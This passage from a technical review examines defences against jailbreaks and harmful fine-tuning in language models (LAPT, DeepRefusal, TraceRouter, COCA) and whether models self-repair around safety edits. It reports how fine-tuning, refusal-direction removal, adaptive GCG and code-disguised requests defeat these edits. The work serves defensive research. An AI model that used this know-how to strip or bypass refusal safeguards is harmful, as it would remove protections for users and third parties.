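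Requests that were vulnerable at one layer tended to be vulnerable at most later layers too. This suggests that the weakness has more to do with how the model processes particular requests than with a fault in one layer.

### LAPT and the moving weak layer

Gu and colleagues used the successful disturbances to build a defence called Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT). For each request, they disturb the layer at which the attack had worked and train the model to give its original safe answer anyway. To limit side effects, they then mix the trained weights with the original ones:

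θ = λ θ_trained + (1 − λ) θ_original

They choose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that keeps accuracy on a common-sense test within five points of the original.

| Model | λ | Weakest layer, before → after | Attack success there, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.2 | 17 → 16 | 33% → 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, chat | 0.5 | 9 → 7 | 60% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.3 | 27 → 14 | 44% → 25% |
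| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 0.5 | 14 → 19 | 36% → 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.2 | 23 → 15 | 40% → 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.1 | 17 → 14 | 35% → 30% |

The Llama-3.1-8B chat model improved least, probably because it kept only a tenth of the change from training. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 82% to 79% in that model and from 91% to 87% in the Qwen chat model. Gu and colleagues do not report over-refusal rates or any tests of the trained models on jailbreak prompts.

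The evidence also lacks safety results for an obvious control, models trained on the same requests and safe answers without any disturbance. Gu and colleagues trained such models but reported only how much time and memory this took. Extra training on refusals might account for some of LAPT's benefit.

In all six models, a different layer was weakest after training, and Gu and colleagues conclude that robustness training moves the weakest layer. But their results put the weakest layer of the unedited Qwen chat model at 14 in one analysis and 19 in another, so the apparent move from 14 to 19 could be measurement error. Many layers have similar success rates, and training makes them more similar, so a few prompts can decide which layer ranks as weakest. The study is good evidence that models have no single, stable weak layer, but weaker evidence that training moves the weakest layer.

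### Fixed layers and fixed paths

A defence that finds the weakest layer once and protects only that layer can fail even if the weakest layer doesn't really move, because the measurement may have picked the wrong layer and the next-weakest may be almost as easy to attack. Some single-layer edits may still work, though. LAPT disturbed particular layers in training and reduced attack success throughout the network, and SafeInt edits one layer to change what all the later ones do.

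In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that a weak point can move. They fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples and found the depth at which restoring the original activations brought refusal back. They then repeated the attack on fresh copies, freezing every layer up to that depth. Refusal still fell almost to zero in all six, much as it did when they froze the same number of layers elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, the recovery depth moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Some movement was inevitable because the attack could change only layers 18 and above, but it succeeded without changing the layers that had seemed decisive.

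Neither study tested a path. A path through layers 10 to 25 would include both the old and the new weak layer in many of these models, which gives it an advantage over a single-layer edit. But it would contain only some of the neurons in each layer, and those might not be the ones that matter after further training. SafeEvo's refusal circuit may have drifted in this way.

The risk of an outdated path depends on whether the method updates it. TraceRouter leaves the weights unchanged, so its path can become outdated only if someone trains the model afterwards. JPU reselects its connections in every training round. The ART defence in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to layers. During training, it computes a refusal direction at every layer and targets the layer where removing that direction makes harmful answers most likely.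 On a small Gemma model, this cut the success rate of the attack that removes the refusal direction from 93% to 49%.

### What the three defences require

| | Circuit breakers | DeepRefusal | LAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Harmful answers and two chosen layers | One refusal direction | Successful disturbances and the layer of each |
| Training cost | LoRA training plus a frozen copy of the model | About 45 minutes on one GPU | 57 seconds on four GPUs for Llama-3.1-8B |
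| Attacks in the original tests | Jailbreak prompts, prefills, altered embeddings and activations | Jailbreak prompts, prefills, removal of the refusal direction | Random disturbances of one layer |

None of the three defences requires tracing a path. LAPT's reported training time understates the total because it excludes the search for successful perturbations, which requires attacking the model at every layer. Of the three, DeepRefusal depends most on a single prior measurement, and its results with a separate direction for each layer show how much can go wrong if that measurement is poor.

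None of the original tests covers an attacker who fine-tunes the defended model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) presents a defence that hides the refusal direction behind a false signal, using a small fraction of the compute needed for training. It reports that an attacker who keeps recomputing the direction remains a challenge for every defence it evaluated.

### Separating depth from tracing

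To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could make the same edit to four sets of neurons:

| | Neurons scored one at a time | Neurons chosen by their influence across layers |
|---|---|---|
| A few neighbouring layers | A | B |
| Many layers | C | D |

All four sets should contain the same total number of neurons and receive equally strong edits, and the two sets in each row should have the same number of neurons in each layer. If only depth matters, C will beat A, and D will do no better than C. If tracing matters, D will beat C.

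Existing results cover parts of this design and are mixed. In the selection test for TraceRouter++, depth worked better on LLaMA3-8B and tracing worked better on LLaVA. Linked neurons did better in Miao and colleagues' matched comparison, but it measured the damage from disrupting them, and neurons that matter for refusal are not necessarily the best ones to edit for protection.

The size of the experiment would depend on the attack used. Detecting a difference as small as the one on LLaMA3-8B (98.4% against 99.5%) with 80% probability takes about 1,300 independent attacks on each version. With an attack as strong as the adaptive GCG test, which succeeded about 27% of the time on that model, about 270 attacks on each version would be enough to detect a fall of ten percentage points in the success rate.

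## Whether a model can route around an edit

The comparisons so far don't settle whether tracing a path makes an edit more robust. Much of the case for tracing rests instead on an argument about how models work, which has five steps:

1. Several routes through the network can carry harmful content, or the signal to refuse.
2. When an edit blocks one component, others make up for it.
3. Attackers can find prompts that use the other routes.
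4. Tracing finds all the routes that matter.
5. An edit can block those routes without disturbing ordinary computation.

The first three steps are reasons to distrust an edit to a single component. Showing that editing a traced path works better also requires the last two steps. The first two steps make the last two harder to establish, because a tracing method has more to find when a model has more routes and those routes compensate better for each other.

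### Several routes to one behaviour

There is good evidence that models can produce refusals by several routes. SafeEvo's separate searches found different circuits that could each produce refusals, and Eswar and colleagues could produce refusals by editing either of two sets of weights. The two sets overlapped little in any of the four models tested, though about ten times as much as a random set would. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) also reports redundant features in a Gemma model and a Llama model.

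Researchers know much less about the routes that harmful content takes. A harmful answer presumably uses many of the same components as any other answer, which would give it many routes. TraceRouter, the main attempt to trace harmful content, seems instead to have traced neurons that help LLaMA3-8B refuse.

### Compensation during a single run

A model can get around an edit in ways that are easy to confuse:

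| | Prompt | Weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | Same | Same | Later layers respond to a missing component |
| Retraining | Same | Changed | Fine-tuning removes refusal even with the early layers frozen |
| Attack search | Changed | Same | An attacker rewrites a prompt until the edited model complies |

Only self-repair happens without further changes to the model or the prompt. Even if a model has no self-repair, fine-tuning or a new prompt could still undo the edit's effect.

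In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's original answer. When they did this to layer 18, layer 20 contributed more. Late feed-forward blocks, which usually lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

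Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads and used ordinary text instead of factual statements. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found such repair, on average, for many heads in the later layers of several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Some losses went almost unrepaired, while other edits left the score higher than before.

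The size of the model also matters. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used sentences in which John gives something to an unnamed person and the model has to supply the other name mentioned, Mary. In six Pythia models trained on the same data, the researchers disabled the heads that retrieve the name, which removed a similar contribution from each model. The last column shows the loss when they also stopped selected later heads from responding.

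| Model | Contribution removed | Loss in output | Share made up | Loss with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smallest models recovered the whole loss, while the two largest recovered about a third. In the largest models, blocking the later heads' responses made the damage worse, so those heads were still responding, but their net effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the responses may partly cancel each other out.

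No single figure for self-repair seems likely to apply to refusal. Most safety studies use models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the lower figures may be the better guide, but McGrath and colleagues found 70% self-repair in a model of about the same size, on a different task and with a whole attention layer disabled.

### What causes self-repair

Part of a model's recovery from an edit comes from rescaling. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before converting it into word scores. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a removed head's contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

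Another part of the apparent repair comes from components that had been partly cancelling the removed one's effect. Suppose a head adds 3 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1.5, for a total of 1.5. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 3. This looks like 50% repair, but no component has replaced the head's contribution.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons gradually and measured what each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict:

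E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A component with negative γ works against the signal and contributes more to the verdict as the signal weakens.

γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well, whereas a backup that switches on only after a loss would bend the line. This is good evidence for standing opposition on this task, but the proportions may not hold more widely because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output favours or suppresses words related to truth.

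True backups may still exist. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues disabled ten name-retrieving heads, and the model recovered 0.97 of the lost score. Known opposing heads accounted for 0.32 of this and all other heads and feed-forward blocks for 0.51, with the rest coming from rescaling. Some of the 0.51 could come from unidentified opposing components. Rushing and Nanda propose that each layer corrects the errors remaining in a draft answer held in the stream, so a later head does a job only if an earlier one has left it undone. They also cite evidence against this idea, including heads whose loss the model doesn't seem to make up for.

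If a safety edit removes a harmful signal, a true backup component can replace that signal. A component that had been opposing the signal can soften the effect of the edit when it stops pushing back, but it cannot replace what was removed.

Layers also counteract each other in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer counteract it more strongly. The paper suggests that this may be why steering often needs a large strength. If so, the next layer may partly undo an edit that adds a vector to the residual stream, without the model needing a separate route around the edit.

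### Compensation in refusal

Few experiments directly measure self-repair in refusal. When steering one attention head in Gemma had little effect, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem suspected that other components were compensating. They did not measure those components, so the head may simply have mattered little.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that removing refusal features at one layer of Gemma-2-9B often changed the form of the refusal. In one test at layer 31, plain refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of answers changed the subject or reframed the request, and the remaining 10% did none of these. Most of the refusal behaviour therefore remained, but the study does not show whether other components compensated for the removal or were already contributing to refusal.

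Other evidence suggests that refusal can be fragile. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found that removing any one of the features it studied could make refusal collapse. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring one feature after the model had started to comply brought refusal back in only 27 of 182 cases. These results fit better with a mechanism that needs several features at once than with one that has a good backup for each feature. With good backups, removing one feature should have had little effect.

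### Whether attacks use the other routes

Some attacks get past edits, as adaptive GCG did with TraceRouter++, but success alone does not show that the harmful content took another route. The prompt might instead have produced a signal too strong for the edit, or kept the model from detecting that the request was harmful. The second explanation seems to fit HARC's weakness against requests disguised as code, which barely triggered either signal.

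JPU's diagnosis is the most direct attempt to show that jailbreaks avoid edited parameters, but its evidence is only suggestive.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives a clearer example of competing routes, though in unedited models. On multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused, an ordinary answer-format instruction cut the estimated refusal probability from about 0.5 to 0.05. In another test, disabling the attention heads that promote the answer letter raised this probability from about 0.008 to 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. The result was weaker in Qwen3-8B. A prompt can therefore activate components that compete with refusal, but disabling the identified heads left most of the suppression in place.

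Researchers could test whether attacks route around an edit by collecting prompts that succeed against the edited model and rerunning them with the edited neurons completely disabled. If the prompts still work, the harmful content does not depend on those neurons. If they stop working, the attack was probably overpowering the edit.

### What an overlap of 0.26 means

To see what the overlap of 0.26 that Yu and colleagues measured means for an edit, suppose two refusal circuits each have n members and share s of them. Their overlap is

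J = s / (2n − s)

Solving for s gives

s = 2Jn / (1 + J) = 0.52n / 1.26 ≈ 0.41n

Two such circuits share about 41% of their members, so an edit to one leaves about 59% of the other untouched.

Yet when Yu and colleagues removed a single circuit, the three models refused at most 0.63% of harmful requests. If other circuits can produce refusals, why didn't they?

The circuits may share an essential component. Suppose a model refuses when component S is active together with either P or Q. Then S and P form one working circuit, and S and Q form another. The two circuits share one of three components, so their overlap is 1/3, not far from the measured 0.26.

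| Removed | Does the model still refuse? |
|---|---|
| P | Yes, through S and Q |
| Q | Yes, through S and P |
| S and P | No |
| P and Q | No |

Removing the first circuit also disables the second, because both depend on S. This would fit the finding that refusal can collapse when one feature is missing. Researchers could test this explanation by removing only the rows that two circuits share, then only the rows they don't share.

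The search provides another explanation, because it also trained the remaining rows to give harmful answers. If a backup outside the circuit had kept producing refusals, this training would have pushed the backup into the circuit. The removal test used new requests, so it was a fair check that the result generalises. But the search had selected the removed rows partly because the model complies without them.

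Most tracing methods are not designed for this and can miss redundant components. In the example, removing either P or Q alone changes nothing, so a method that tests one component at a time would give both a score of zero. TraceRouter's score depends on how active a neuron was before the edit, so it also gives zero to a backup neuron that stays inactive until the main route fails.

Routes can also differ between types of harm. In Qwen3, Eswar and colleagues found an overlap of 0.445 between the weights selected for hate and for crime, and 0.287 between those for medical and legal requests. The overlap between either of the first two categories and either of the last two was at most 0.13. By the same formula, sets of equal size would share about 62%, 45% and at most 23% of their weights. A path traced with prompts about crime might therefore miss most of the weights that matter for medical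 requests.

### Whether edits hold on unfamiliar jailbreaks

If an edit acts on the harmful concept itself, it should also work on jailbreaks that look nothing like its training prompts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* with two existing methods, neither of which traces a path. ReFT edits the residual stream with the same formula as SafeInt, and LoFiT adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. The researchers trained both on 10,000 harmful requests with refusals and 60,000 helpful examples.

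They also tried different training data. In their own method, Concept Concentration (COCA), the model first writes out which unsafe concepts a request contains, then refuses or answers. The table shows attack success on plain harmful requests and average attack success across six types of unfamiliar jailbreak.

| Model and edit | Plain requests | Unfamiliar jailbreaks | Plain requests, COCA | Unfamiliar jailbreaks, COCA |
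|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReFT | 6.0% | 44.3% | 0.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT | 2.5% | 44.9% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReFT | 6.5% | 39.5% | 2.7% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoFiT | 6.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 16.9% |

Without COCA, edits that looked nearly perfect on plain requests failed on about 40% or more of the jailbreaks. This is a serious concern for any edit that researchers select and test with similar prompts. But it does not show that the edits were in the wrong place, because COCA used the same kinds of edit with different training data and did much better. Reasoning examples from an earlier method, SRG, also reduced LoFiT's average to 17.1% on Llama and 18.6% on Qwen. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reasoning before answering, with a smaller gain from naming the concepts.

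COCA achieved this while reducing over-refusal on XSTest from 32.8% to 21.2% for Qwen with LoFiT. For Llama with LoFiT, the average score on mathematics and coding rose slightly, but requests disguised as code still succeeded 36% of the time, down from 77%.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of why edits fail. An edit h′ = Ph + b removes all linear information about harm if

P · Cov(h, z) = 0

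where z marks whether a request is harmful. They treat this as full independence from harm, but zero covariance rules out only linear relationships. The pair of neurons that TraceRouter++ would leave unchanged, equal on harmless prompts and different on harmful ones, already meets this condition, yet together the two reveal every harmful prompt.

Their main theorem is a stronger claim, and it is false. According to the theorem, among all edits that make activations fully independent of harm, the one with the least distortion replaces every activation with the overall average, which would also erase all useful information. As a counterexample, suppose the first neuron is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the second carries unrelated useful information, also as 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Setting the first neuron to 0.5 removes all information about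 harm, keeps the second neuron intact and causes an average squared change of 0.25. Replacing both neurons with their averages causes a change of 0.5.

The proof wrongly treats any edited activation that is independent of harm as constant. Perfect erasure can remove useful information when that information is mixed with information about harm, but the theorem does not show that it always does.

### Neurons that serve several functions

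Whether an edit disrupts ordinary computation depends on how the model's concepts overlap. Most neurons help represent several concepts, so selecting particular neurons does not isolate one concept.

Suppose a two-neuron model represents harm along (0.6, 0.8) and a benign concept along (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere. An edit then sets the second neuron to zero because it contributes more to the harm signal than the first.

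| Request | Activation | Harm signal | Benign signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful, edited | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Harmless | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |
| Harmless, edited | (4, 0) | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The edit leaves over a third of the harm signal in place. It also weakens the benign signal and makes the harmless request look somewhat harmful. Projecting out the harm direction would avoid all three problems, but only because the harm and benign directions are at right angles. A model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles.

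Selected neurons can also depend on each other causally. In the models where two neurons carried most of the true-or-false verdict, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in each neuron alone and then in both. For small changes, weakening both altered later components by more than the sum of the two separate effects. When only one was weakened, the other still carried part of the signal. Side effects measured one neuron at a time may therefore poorly predict the effect of editing a whole path.

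Safety edits have had mixed effects on benchmarks. TraceRouter only slightly reduced accuracy on a knowledge test, while the edits by Eswar and colleagues seriously reduced performance on mathematics. Even a small loss may understate the damage to ordinary computation, because later components may be compensating for it through self-repair. If larger models compensate less, as they did in the name-retrieval task, an edit that looks harmless in a small model could do more damage in a large one.

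### Which steps have direct support

For refusal, the best-supported step is that several routes exist, but this is not the case for harmful content. Self-repair in language models is also well established, though most of the evidence comes from tasks where models recall facts, retrieve names or judge whether statements are true. The amount of self-repair in refusal is unknown, and the fragility of some refusal features suggests that it may often be small.

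Attacks on edited models often succeed, but there is still little direct evidence that they work by taking another route through the model. The claim that tracing finds every important route has the least support, because redundancy can hide components and the selected weights vary with the type of harm. Some edits leave ordinary abilities largely intact, but researchers have to measure this for each edit because choosing separate neurons does not guarantee it.
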